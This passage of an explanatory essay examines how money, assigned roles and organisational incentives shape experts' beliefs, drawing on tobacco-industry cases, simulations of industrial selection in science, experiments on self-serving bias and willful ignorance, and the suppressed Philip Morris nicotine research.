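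The British tobacco manufacturers employed Fisher as a consultant at about this time, and it is unclear whether he formed his opinion before they paid him. His reasons certainly predated the payments, because he had championed randomised experiments since the 1920s and worked on genetics for even longer. Frank Yates and Kenneth Mather, who wrote the Royal Society's memoir of him, thought that anyone who attributed his interest in the question to the consultancy had misjudged him. They attributed it to a dislike of puritanism and perhaps the comfort he found in tobacco.

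But Fisher was not very strict in examining his own hypothesis that a gene causes both smoking and lung cancer. In 1959 the American statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues worked out how common such a gene would have to be among smokers. If smoking itself is harmless, then however dangerous the gene is, it can't make the ratio of cancer rates between smokers and non-smokers larger than the ratio of carriers in the two groups. So if smokers get lung cancer nine times as often, the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them, and nobody has found a gene like that. Fisher was both convinced and hired, and he seems to have defended tobacco mainly because he was convinced.

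Hans Eysenck, a prominent psychologist in London, argued that personality helped explain both who smoked and who got cancer. He had developed his theory that personality is largely inherited before he became known for his views on smoking. *The Independent* reported in 1996 that he had received more than £800,000 from a fund run by American tobacco lawyers. He replied that he did not care who paid for research as long as somebody did.

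Eysenck and his colleague Ronald Grossarth-Maticek published results in which personality predicted deaths from cancer far better than smoking did. In 2019 an enquiry at King's College London judged 26 of their joint papers unsafe. That is a good reason to ignore the results, but it does not show that Eysenck knew they were bad. He had defended his theory for decades and may not have looked very hard at data that confirmed it.

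### The physicists and their politics

R.J. Reynolds hired Frederick Seitz, a physicist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, to help it give away about $45 million for medical research, starting in 1979. *Vanity Fair* reported in 2006 that he had earned about $585,000 from this work. He told the magazine that the company did not want the programme to look at the health effects of smoking, so he knew which question his employer was avoiding. Some of the research was excellent, and one recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize.

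The tobacco money poorly explains Seitz's later doubts about global warming, since a cigarette maker had no obvious stake in the issue. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which defended President Reagan's plan for a missile shield. Five years later the institute published a report that attributed much of the observed warming to the sun.

Fred Singer, who had worked on rockets and weather satellites, is harder to classify. In 1970 he edited a book on the global effects of pollution, and he then worked for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). By the 1990s he had consulted for oil companies and was disputing the case for regulating several pollutants. He also reviewed a 1994 report, partly funded by the Tobacco Institute, that attacked the EPA's findings on secondhand smoke. His opinions changed over a period in which he did paid work for industry several times,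 so the order of events does little to show whether he was hired or convinced.

In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway argue that political conviction motivated these scientists more than money did. They follow four physicists, Frederick Seitz, Fred Singer, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, who had made their careers in Cold War science and strongly opposed communism. According to Oreskes and Conway, the four came to see environmental regulation as another route to government control of people's lives.

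The main evidence that they were convinced is that some or all of the four took the same side on acid rain, the ozone hole, secondhand smoke and global warming. These questions belong to different sciences and affect different industries, and a scientist motivated only by a cigarette company's money would have had no reason to argue about ozone. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, take the most striking message of Oreskes and Conway's book to be that the most effective propagandists were prestigious scientists, often from other fields, "with a political ax to grind". A scientist with sincere political beliefs can still deceive people. Oreskes and Conway also accuse the four of misrepresenting evidence, and someone who believes that freedom is at stake may feel entitled to do so.

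William O'Keefe and Jeff Kueter of the Marshall Institute complained that the book treats legitimate scientific disagreement as deceit. O'Keefe had himself been a senior official of the American Petroleum Institute. Nierenberg's son Nicolas and two co-authors studied the records of a 1983 climate report that Nierenberg oversaw and concluded that its calm tone reflected the views of the whole panel. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen argued that Seitz, Nierenberg and Jastrow were also reacting to the declining status of physicists like themselves. *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* (Brandt 2012) gives money a larger role, describing a tobacco campaign that depended on creating conflicts of interest between industry and academics.

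The consistent pattern is good evidence that politics affected how these men read the science. It can't show that any particular report was dishonest, so the younger Nierenberg's objection should be answered from the documents. Brandt's point is compatible with the book, because money can explain why so many people hear a view that a scientist holds out of conviction. The thesis fits the physicists better than it fits Little or Eysenck, who had theories of their own to protect.

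Willie Soon, an aerospace engineer at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that the sun has caused much of the recent warming. He was publishing on the sun and climate by the mid-1990s. Documents made public in 2015 showed that he had since received more than $1.2 million from fossil-fuel interests. In reports to one funder he called papers "deliverables," an ordinary term in research contracts. His failure to disclose this funding in at least eleven papers is more serious. Soon said that money had never motivated his research. That may be true, but he withheld a fact that readers needed to judge for themselves.

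### Historians as tobacco witnesses

Cigarette companies now often argue in court that smokers always knew the risks, and they pay historians and political scientists to testify to this. KFF Health News' *Some Academics Quietly Take Side Jobs Helping Tobacco Companies In Court* reports that many of these witnesses rely on a 1954 Gallup poll in which 90% of Americans had heard that smoking might cause lung cancer. The figure is genuine, but in 1998 Gallup objected that one such witness had confused hearing about a danger with believing in it, and said its other surveys showed a lot of public doubt in the 1950s and 1960s.

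John Geer, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, testified that the evidence of public awareness was "rock-solid clear". He charged more than $300 an hour and earned up to a quarter of his annual income from this work. In 2014 he said that he had never seen Gallup's objection or spent any time on the public archive of tobacco company documents. A witness can defend leaving out those documents because smokers in the 1950s could not read them either, but the documents also record how the companies tried to keep smokers in doubt. A historian who never reads them can give a technically accurate account of the warnings and miss the companies' campaign against those warnings.

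The companies' lawyers also screened their experts. In 1985 they decided not to use Robert Sobel, who had written a history of the cigarette, because some of his findings conflicted with their defence. The History News Network counts at least 29 historians who have testified for the industry, and cites David Rothman, a historian of medicine at Columbia University, who argued that historians can be expert witnesses without compromising their integrity. He may well be right about each of them, but the jury hears only from the defence historians the lawyers selected.

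### How selection by funders works

A company can do the same thing with scientific research by funding researchers who already hold convenient views. This selection by funders doesn't change any researcher's mind. Suppose a product is harmful and ten honest scientists each publish five studies of it. Eight follow people for twenty years, and 80% of their studies detect the harm. The other two follow people for six months, which they sincerely consider long enough, and only 20% of their studies detect it. The company then pays the two short-term researchers to do twenty more studies each, and they publish every result.

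| | Studies | Found harm | Found no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight long-term researchers | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Two short-term researchers, unfunded | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| All ten, without company money | 50 | 34 | 16 |
| Two short-term researchers, funded | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| All ten, with company money | 90 | 42 | 48 |

The company's money reduces the share of studies that find harm from 68% to 47%. Nobody has lied, changed their mind or hidden a result, but anyone who counts studies will think the product is probably safe. The effect can also outlast the money. If newcomers adopt methods in proportion to the number of studies that use them, about 56% of the next generation will use the short method. Even if the company then stops paying, only about 47% of the newcomers' studies will find harm.

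*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes a case in which companies' choices about which scientists to fund led to deaths. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard was cautious and judged the drugs by whether patients died, which took years to find out. Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded the quicker work. When Winkle noticed potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts. Morganroth kept his views and became very influential, and suppression of irregular beats became the standard measure. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By one estimate, they had caused tens of thousands of deaths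 or more.

A sceptic could reply that the money must have influenced Morganroth without his noticing. Holman and Bruner therefore built a simulation of scientists whom money cannot influence:

1. Twenty scientists compare a drug with no treatment. Doing without the drug is better, with a success rate of 50% against 45%, but each scientist's method makes either option look somewhat better or worse than it is.
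2. In each round, the scientists test whichever option they think is better. They share results with colleagues and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.
3. The company funds anyone whose method makes the drug look more than three percentage points better than it is. The money pays for extra trials and has no direct effect on what the recipient believes.
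4. Occasionally a scientist leaves. The replacement copies the method of someone in the field, and is more likely to copy a scientist who runs more trials.

Without company money, the scientists ran between 50 and 100 trials per round. Giving the funded ones an extra 20 made the community noticeably less likely to settle on the right answer, and an extra 100 lowered the chance further. The company had no effect if all the scientists used the same method, because then it had nobody to select. Adding a public agency that funded the most productive scientists made matters worse, because company money had helped some of them become productive.

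Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection*, object that no real company knows in advance how favourable each scientist's method is. In their version of the simulation, the company has to learn this from results, and it can still disrupt the scientists' consensus. Both simulations show that selection alone can bias a field, but neither measures how much of the bias in a real field it has caused.

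A company can sometimes mislead policy makers without funding any scientists. Weatherall and colleagues simulated scientists who test a new practice that succeeds 55% of the time against an old one that succeeds 50% of the time. If each study has ten trials, about 26% of studies will, by chance, show the new practice succeeding less than half the time. Twenty honest scientists would therefore produce about five misleading results per round. A propagandist sends these results to policy makers. The policy makers also hear directly from some of the scientists, and they update their beliefs on everything they receive. Under many conditions, the scientists converged on the truth while the policy makers became almost certain of the opposite.

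Large studies are a good defence, because fewer than one in a thousand studies with a thousand trials each would mislead in this way. A propagandist who pays for his own research therefore benefits from splitting it into small studies. A thousand one-trial studies would give him about 450 failures that he could publish and 550 successes that he could hide, while a single large study would almost certainly reveal the truth. Policy makers also did better when they listened to more scientists, though they never allowed for the possibility that somebody was choosing what they read.

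A company that knows its product is dangerous can therefore run a deliberate campaign entirely through sincere experts. It only has to find them and pay for their work or publicise it. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes the cigarette companies' plan much as I have here, as an effort to amplify scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and disease. An expert's sincerity is therefore not evidence that his sponsor is honest. The industry's research body even supported Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His results were useful to the companies whenever someone blamed cigarettes for the disease.

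## How does a financial stake change what a person believes?

Funders can bias a field by choosing which researchers to support, without changing anybody's mind, but money may also change what people believe. We can't tell from the careers of Fisher and Seitz whether it does, because nobody knows what either man would have thought without his consultancy. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning people a stake at random. If people who read the same evidence reach different conclusions depending on which side a coin toss put them on, the assignment must have caused the difference.

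The experimenters also have to find out what people believe, which may differ from what they say. They usually pay for accurate answers, often given in private, so that people who are only pretending to think their side is right have a reason to answer honestly.

### Two readings of one lawsuit

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer published the best-known of these experiments in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two people read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560. They then had half an hour to settle,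 and both paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that the motorcyclists' guesses in this series of experiments averaged almost twice the drivers'. The three researchers ran the same case again with business students, who earned points towards their grades. Among the 26 pairs given no help correcting the bias, the motorcyclist's guess exceeded the driver's by an average of $21,783, more than two-thirds of the actual award.

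The 1995 experiment helps to test whether the motorcyclists named high figures as a bargaining tactic, because it varied when people learned their side. Half knew it before they read the testimony. The other half read the testimony and guessed the award first, then learned their side just before negotiating. During the negotiation, everyone had the same reasons to bargain hard, but the pairs who had read the case without a side settled more often. The difference must therefore have come from how people had read the testimony. The likely reason, according to Autor, is that people find it easier to take in information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate they have already made.

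*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann 2020) reports that Hippel and Hoeppner replicated the lawsuit experiments in 2019. But those experiments gave each person both a side to identify with and money that depended on winning, so they do not show which of the two changed what people believed.

### Is it the money or the side?

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tried to separate lying from sincere belief. They began with 139 professional auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms, who judged five hypothetical cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those hired by the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, and those hired by the investor 21%. The difference was modest, and the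 two groups' own valuations did not differ reliably. However, these auditors were unusually wary. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

The auditors had no real client or fee, so Moore and colleagues ran two more experiments with members of the public, mostly young adults. Each experiment had 112 participants in groups of four, with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an adviser to each. The advisers gave their clients a report and then wrote a private valuation that only the experimenters would see. A panel of professors had valued the company at $14 million, and advisers earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of that figure. In the third experiment, the buyers and sellers also gave private valuations and earned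 money for accuracy.

| Who gave the private valuation | Buyer's side | Seller's side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisers, second experiment | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| Advisers, third experiment | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |
| Buyers and sellers themselves, third experiment | $11.0 million | $18.4 million |

In the second experiment, some advisers received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped for a further payment at the client's discretion. How they were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Even the advisers on a flat fee favoured their clients, though they gained nothing by it. Moore and colleagues suggest that money is such an obvious motive that people can attribute their partisan behaviour to the pay without changing their beliefs, whereas someone who has taken a side for less obvious reasons has to explain it to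 himself.

The experiment is too small to show that pay is irrelevant. It divided 56 advisers among six combinations of side and pay, about nine in each, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

The advisers also knew that their role had affected them, but not by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by an average of $0.13 million, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were. Advisers who knew their figure was false should have declined the bet.

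Spamann found that being assigned a side had a large effect on students' predictions, even with no money at stake. Over six semesters, 391 law students argued a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading. More than half of those assigned to the government's side predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of those assigned to the defendant's. Students who played the judges were in between. In most of these classes, the students had known their side for 40 minutes or less. They gave their predictions anonymously after the argument, and a reminder to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

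Because nobody knows the true odds in such a case, the gap shows only that at least one side was biased, not which one. Spamann also doubts that "motivated reasoning" is the right name for it, since the students stayed biased after they had stopped being advocates and no longer had a reason to want either result. They may have thought mostly of arguments for one side, and then found those arguments easier to remember. If so, a person can acquire a self-serving belief just by doing his job, and will still hold it after the incentive is gone.

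Money seems to matter when people learn about it before they see the evidence. In "Bribing the Self" (2020), Uri Gneezy and colleagues asked advisers to recommend one of two investments to a client and paid them a bonus for recommending a particular one. Some advisers learned about the bonus before they examined the investments. Others learned about it only after they had examined them and formed a judgement. The advisers who knew from the start were more likely to recommend the investment that paid them.

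The most likely explanation is that the first group could find reasons to prefer the investment that paid the bonus while they were still making up their minds. The second group would have had to contradict a judgement they had already reached, and some of them were unwilling to. If the advisers had just been lying for the money, the timing should have made little difference, since both groups knew about the bonus by the time they gave their advice. A drug company's new sales representative is in the same position as the first group, because he knows about his commission before he reads anything about the drug.

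### Believing in order to persuade

The biologist Robert Trivers and the psychologist William von Hippel proposed in 2011 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better. A liar has to keep both the truth and his story in mind, may look nervous, and faces punishment if caught. A person who believes his own exaggeration avoids most of this. Natural selection may therefore have favoured people who become more confident when they have somebody to convince. The usual rival explanation is that people think well of themselves because it feels good.

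The two explanations make different predictions. If overconfidence only feels good, it should not depend on whether there is anyone to persuade. Schwardmann and van der Weele, in *Deception and self-deception* (2019), tested this with 288 people who took an intelligence test in groups of four:

1. After the test, the experimenters told half of the participants that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers", face to face, that they had done well. The other half did not yet know about the interviews.
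2. Everyone privately stated the chance that he or she was in the top two of the group. The payment rule made an honest answer the best strategy.
3. The people in the first half then received a hint about their result, which was right three times in four.
4. They met the employers, whose part the second half now played, and spoke one sentence giving their chance of being in the top two. The employers earned money for judging them correctly.

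Two of every four people are in the top two, so the average answer at the second step should have been 50%. Those who did not know about the interviews said 57.8% on average, and those who expected to persuade others said 62.0%. This 4.2-point difference is statistically significant at the 5% level only if one unusually modest participant is included. But a second experiment with 400 people produced a larger difference, 60.8% against 54.4%.

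The hints let the experimenters check whether the extra confidence was useful, because a wrong hint changed a person's confidence by luck, without changing how well he had done. Each additional percentage point of private confidence raised the employers' estimate by about a third of a point. Most of that effect remained after the experimenters controlled for the number the person had said aloud, so the employers seem to have picked up something in his manner too. The theory also implies that real belief should help most in front of people who are good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele gave some employers a short tutorial in lie detection but found no reliable effect of confidence on those employers' judgements.

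*Strategically delusional* (Soldà, Ke and colleagues, 2020) also found that people overestimated their test results more when they expected to persuade others. Participants looked for information in a way that would bring them good news, and the confidence they gained made them more persuasive. Von Hippel co-wrote the paper, so it is not a fully independent test of his theory, but its main result agrees with the other experiments.

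A 2022 study by Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele tested whether being assigned a side changes what people believe. It took place at international debating competitions, where organisers randomly assign teams to argue for or against a motion. Debaters came to believe facts that favoured their side and became more confident in its case, even though experienced debaters know the assignment is arbitrary and have often argued the opposite of what they think. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of hearing the other side's arguments and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger.

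A company founder spends much of his time persuading investors, customers and recruits. If these experiments are a guide, this makes him more confident in his product, which in turn makes him more convincing. An investor who takes a founder's conviction as a sign that the product works may therefore be responding to the effects of earlier sales pitches.

### A simple model of a chosen belief

Economists often describe motivated belief as a trade-off between the benefits of a comfortable belief and the costs of distorting the evidence. The following is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. A founder's product has a true risk p of causing a serious accident, and he settles on a believed risk q. The gain from believing the risk lower is s, and it includes sleeping better and selling more confidently. The cost of distortion is c, which covers the effort of explaining evidence away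 and the mistakes that follow from being wrong. He ends up with whichever q makes this expression as large as possible:

−s·q − (c/2)(q − p)²

The first part gets better as he lowers q. The second gets worse as q moves away from the truth, slowly at first and then faster. At the best point a tiny further change in q makes no difference, so −s − c(q − p) = 0, which gives:

q = p − s/c

With a true risk of 20%, s = 12 and c = 100, the ratio s/c is 12 percentage points and he believes the risk is 8%. The totals show why he goes no further:

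| Believed risk | Burden of the belief (s·q) | Cost of distortion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (the truth) | 2.40 | 0 | −2.40 |
| 14% | 1.68 | 0.18 | −1.86 |
| 8% | 0.96 | 0.72 | −1.68 |
| 2% | 0.24 | 1.62 | −1.86 |
| 0% | 0 | 2.00 | −2.00 |

If better evidence makes distortion twice as hard, his estimate of the risk rises to 14%. A campaigner who benefits from alarm has a negative s and, with the same numbers, would put the risk at 32%.

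In this model, the founder underestimates the risk by the same 12 percentage points however large it is. If the true risk were 60%, he would believe it was 48% and would probably still be worried enough to act. If it were 10%, the formula would give a negative number, so he would believe there was no risk. Motivated belief may therefore be most dangerous when the risk is fairly small but the accident would be terrible, because the bias can then reduce the perceived risk to zero.

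The founder's bias also depends on who bears the losses from his mistakes. If his stake and what he stands to lose by being wrong both become ten times larger, s/c stays the same, and so does his belief. But if he keeps the profits while customers suffer most of the accidents, s grows faster than c, and he becomes more biased as the company grows. Stockton Rush is a difficult case for this model because he risked his own life by riding in Titan. He might still fit it if he was already so sure the hull would hold that he never felt that risk.

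Nobody works out a belief in this way, and the curve that represents the penalty for distortion is chosen for convenience. The founder also does not have to know p, which can stand for what he would have concluded from the same evidence if he had no stake. The model leaves out Kunda's point that he needs a respectable case for his belief, without which he may not be able to reach 8% at all.

### From small bonuses to fortunes

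The money in these experiments was trivial compared with a founder's shares. The rewards for accuracy were also small, at $1 in the lawsuit experiment and $3 for the advisers, and some people will give up $3 to stay loyal to a client or avoid looking inconsistent. Paying for accuracy therefore makes it less likely that participants were insincere, but doesn't rule it out. The advisers' losing bets and the ten-times-larger rewards for debaters make it less likely still. Overall, there is strong evidence that taking a side changes what people believe, but less evidence about how much a larger payment changes those beliefs.

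The size of the effect varies a lot. Expecting to persuade an employer moved people's beliefs by four to six percentage points, while having a side in the lawsuit almost doubled their guesses. One likely reason is that the testimony was more open to interpretation than a test the participants had just taken.

Participants in most of these experiments also held their roles for an hour or less, while an executive may hold his for twenty years. That gives him far longer to collect reasons for what he wants to believe, but he also gets accident reports and complaints that might correct his beliefs. We can't tell from these experiments which influence matters more.

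Some evidence comes from people with real stakes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a study in which researchers asked teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other school districts were a fair comparison for setting pay. The researchers found self-serving judgements of fairness there too. Autor raises the obvious objections that this was a survey, not an experiment, and that negotiators may answer strategically even when a researcher is asking.

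### When colleagues share the delusion

These experiments all studied individuals, but most claims about a product's risks come from organisations, where people influence one another's beliefs. "Groupthink" (2013), by the economist Roland Bénabou, presents a mathematical model in which one person's denial can make his colleagues more likely to deny the same thing, depending on whether his denial harms or helps them.

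Suppose an engineer with most of her savings in company shares sees a test result suggesting that the main product has a fatal flaw. If her colleagues are facing the problem, they will stop selling the product and repair it, and she will lose some money. That is unpleasant but bearable, so she can accept the result. If they are ignoring the problem and spending everything on expansion, the result means that the company will probably collapse, and she can't stop that on her own. The truth is now much more painful, so she has a stronger motive to decide that the test was faulty. Once she does, she adds to the denial that makes the truth worse for everybody else, a pattern Bénabou calls mutually assured delusion.

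A colleague's excessive optimism sometimes helps the others, for example by making him work harder on a shared project. Bad news is then less frightening, because he will keep working whatever happens, and the others have less reason to deny it. So a group doesn't always reinforce its members' illusions. Denial spreads when an organisation's mistakes will hurt its members and they can neither correct those mistakes nor easily leave.

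In a hierarchy, denial spreads mostly downwards. Employees depend on the chief executive's decisions far more than he depends on any one of theirs, so they have a much stronger reason to share his denial than he has to share theirs. In Bénabou's account, people also have a reason to silence a colleague who brings bad news, even when it is useful, because he makes it harder for them to go on believing what they want to. OceanGate's dismissal of David Lochridge fits this, although Rush may have just thought Lochridge was wrong.

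The account is a theory, and it is hard to test against a real company. Employees who stay quiet about a flaw for fear of losing their jobs look the same as employees who have stopped believing the flaw exists, at least until someone reads their private messages. The theory does suggest that unanimous confidence inside a firm is weak evidence that a product is safe. Agreement among a hundred employees that the risk is low would be impressive if each had studied the test results and reached that conclusion independently, but it may add little to the chief executive's opinion if most of them hold shares and took their view from him.

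## How do insiders avoid learning about a risk?

An employee who has seen a bad test result has to report it, hide it or explain it away. If nobody runs the test, she doesn't have to do any of these. Not running it can make sense, because knowing the result can leave a company worse off. Someone who gets unwelcome information can usually disregard it and be no worse off, but a company that learns of a defect may have to warn customers or withdraw the product. A report can also come out in court years later, as Helmut Wakeham's information about smoking in pregnancy did. And people who know that their product injures customers have to stop selling it or live with their decision to keep selling it.

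Suppose there is a 20% chance that a product has a dangerous flaw, which a $1 million test would reveal and $100 million would fix. Left alone, the flaw would do $500 million of harm. The company expects to pay $50 million of that if it did not know about the flaw, and $400 million if it knew and did nothing. With these invented numbers, the average costs are:

| | Company pays | Customers bear |
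|---|---|---|
| Test, and fix any flaw | $1m + 20% of $100m = $21m | Nothing |
| Do not test | 20% of $50m = $10m | 20% of $450m = $90m |

The company saves $11 million by staying ignorant, and its customers lose $90 million. The company would gain from testing only if it expected to pay more than $105 million for a flaw it did not know about.

### Declining free information

The best-known experiment on this is by Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. One person chose between two options that paid both him and a stranger. He could see that A paid him $6 and B paid him $5, but he could not see which of two equally likely sets of payments the stranger faced:

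| | If he chooses A | If he chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Their interests conflict | He gets $6, the stranger $1 | He gets $5, the stranger $5 |
| Their interests agree | He gets $6, the stranger $5 | He gets $5, the stranger $1 |

In one experiment, participants could click a button to find out for free whether their interests conflicted with a stranger's, but 44% never clicked. When participants could see from the start that their interests conflicted, 74% gave up a dollar so that the stranger would get four more, compared with only 37% of those in the same conflict who could stay ignorant of it.

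Some participants may just have been too lazy to click. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009), Larson and Capra therefore ran the game with paper folders, so that learning the stranger's payments took the same effort as not learning them. Even the experimenters could not tell who had chosen what. Fifty-three percent still chose not to know, but the experiment had only 54 participants, and half of them made no choices that affected anyone's pay.

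Inertia does matter, though. Grossman (2014), in *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences*, found that 45% of participants stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the payments, 25% when they had to click either way, and 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant. If company managers are similar, far more of them will fail to order a worrying study than will refuse to read one they receive.

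*Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) pooled 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people in variations of the game. Forty percent avoided easily available information, and the chance to avoid it reduced generous choices by 15.6 percentage points. The avoidance rate ranged from 16% to 73% across the 14 studies compared in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025). People avoided information less when it was easier to get, and more when they were short of time.

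Researchers disagree about why people don't look. Vu and colleagues concluded that most people wanted an excuse to be selfish, partly because those who stayed ignorant mostly took the larger payment, option A. But a person who hasn't looked has no reason to take less. The stranger gets $3 on average from either option, so choosing B costs the chooser a dollar without improving the stranger's average payment. Someone who wasn't paying attention would also choose A.

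tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, tested this by giving the same people several kinds of choice. When they were dividing money between themselves and a charity, 22.5% left the charity's payment hidden. When they were dividing it between two charities and had nothing to gain, 20.4% still did not look. Even when one option was plainly better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% did not look.

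Only about a fifth of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake closely fitted the excuse-seeking pattern. They chose to look at the payments in the other situations, and they were generous when they could see the payments but selfish when they could avoid seeing them. The true share may be higher, because the more selfish participants were more likely to drop out, and a consistently selfish person may also prefer not to know whom he hurts. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to assume that a manager with an unread report is avoiding it deliberately. He may be busy, or he may dislike hard decisions even when he has no stake in them.

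### Methods that organisations use

An organisation has more ways to avoid knowledge than a person playing a game, and each has a respectable use as well:

| Method | How it keeps a risk out of sight | Honest reason for doing the same |
|---|---|---|
| Not commissioning a study | There is no result for anyone to act on or leak | The study costs too much or would settle little |
| Stopping a study | Early signs of trouble never become a finding | The method is flawed or priorities have changed |
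| Routing results through lawyers | The company may be able to withhold the documents in a lawsuit | The company needs legal advice |
| Dividing knowledge between departments | The people who speak in public never see the results | Staff need only what their own work requires |
| Not writing things down | No record shows who knew | Careless notes can mislead later readers |

The last three mostly conceal knowledge that somebody in the company already has. In the United States, a client can usually withhold confidential requests for legal advice from the other side in a lawsuit. Telling a lawyer a fact doesn't make it secret, but a study that lawyers commission to prepare for a case can be very hard for opponents to obtain. An executive who learns of a danger from such a study and then denies it in public is lying, just as he would be if the study had come from his own laboratory.

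### Philip Morris's nicotine laboratory

Philip Morris used most of these methods on one small laboratory in Richmond, Virginia, according to DeNoble, the scientist who ran its experiments. *Written Direct*, his testimony in the US government's racketeering case, describes rats that kept pressing a lever to receive nicotine through a vein. They stopped when given a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, but not when given one that blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, so they were evidently pressing for the effect on the brain.

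Victor DeNoble did not claim that this proved nicotine addictive. Rats work less hard for nicotine than for cocaine, and he wrote memos explaining to managers that a drug can reward an animal without being addictive. But the National Institute on Drug Abuse used the same basic test to check whether people might abuse a drug.

In 1982 DeNoble presented the work at the company's New York headquarters. One executive, Ross Millhiser, asked why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". Early in 1983 lawyers arrived at the laboratory and spent about six months reviewing and copying its documents. DeNoble's managers explained that the industry faced the threat of lawsuits. They had let him submit a paper on the rats to the journal *Psychopharmacology*, which accepted it. In July, two months before it was due to appear, they made him withdraw it.

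That November Shep Pollack, a senior executive whom DeNoble believed to be the president of Philip Morris USA, came to watch the rats with a company lawyer, Fred Newman. Pollack asked, "Does this mean that it's addicting?" Before DeNoble could reply, Newman told him not to answer. In January 1984 managers told DeNoble to expand the laboratory. On 5 April they closed it and ordered him to stop the experiments and kill the animals. He remembers being told that this was because the work was "inconsistent with the industry's position in litigation".

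The closure prevented the company from learning more, but it is better evidence of concealment than of ignorance, because managers had been reading DeNoble's reports for years. They also wanted some of his research to continue. He had found that rats pressed harder for nicotine combined with acetaldehyde, another chemical in smoke, and executives in New York asked which ratio was most rewarding. For a time he had to call acetaldehyde "E-44". In September 1983 managers discussed moving the work to Switzerland, to a university, or to an outside laboratory that he would set up after they fired him, which they would have had no reason to do if they had only wanted not to know.

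Newman's interruption is a clearer example of avoiding knowledge, because it kept an expert's opinion from Pollack, the executive who had asked for it. But Pollack had just watched the demonstration, so he had some reason to suspect the answer. The law of willful blindness is aimed at people in roughly his position. DeNoble's superiors also asked him to review outside claims that nicotine was addictive as if he were an outsider. They wanted a public response that contained nothing from the company's research centre. A spokesman could have given that response sincerely without hearing about the rats.

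Managers encouraged DeNoble to publish only one of his studies, and its result was good news for the company. He and a colleague found that rats did not change their behaviour when they stopped receiving nicotine, which suggested that the drug did not cause physical dependence. In 1983 his manager described this as "[m]ost important for PM and the industry".

The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that after a congressman released the withdrawn paper in 1994, Philip Morris denied both that its research had found nicotine addictive and that it had suppressed the results. The first denial may be literally true, by DeNoble's own account of what the rat studies could prove. Deseret News' *Firm forced withdrawal of '83 study on nicotine* reports that executives also pointed to his published studies but would not comment on the withdrawn one. He had published a paper in 1981, but that does not answer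 the complaint that they made him withdraw another.

The stated reason for closing the laboratory depends on DeNoble's memory, and he was testifying against a company that had dismissed his work. But his account fits what happened before and after. The Los Angeles Times explained in July 1994 that smokers' lawyers might have treated the research as a tacit admission that smoking was addictive and dangerous. The company kept restricting the results after he left. It refused him permission to publish in 1985, and in 1986 one of its lawyers wrote to warn him that a conference talk had breached his confidentiality agreement.

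### The allegations against Meta

School districts suing Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accuse it of stopping research for a similar reason. According to court filings made public in November 2025, Meta worked with the survey company Nielsen in 2020 on a study called Project Mercury. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs allege that Meta then ended the work and internally dismissed the result as caused by negative media coverage, although some staff considered it valid. One employee allegedly compared keeping quiet about it to what the tobacco companies had done.

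Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs were relying on cherry-picked quotations. The objection to the method is reasonable. People know when they have given up Facebook, so those who have heard it is bad for them may report feeling better because they expect to. But a flawed pilot study is normally a reason to run a better one.

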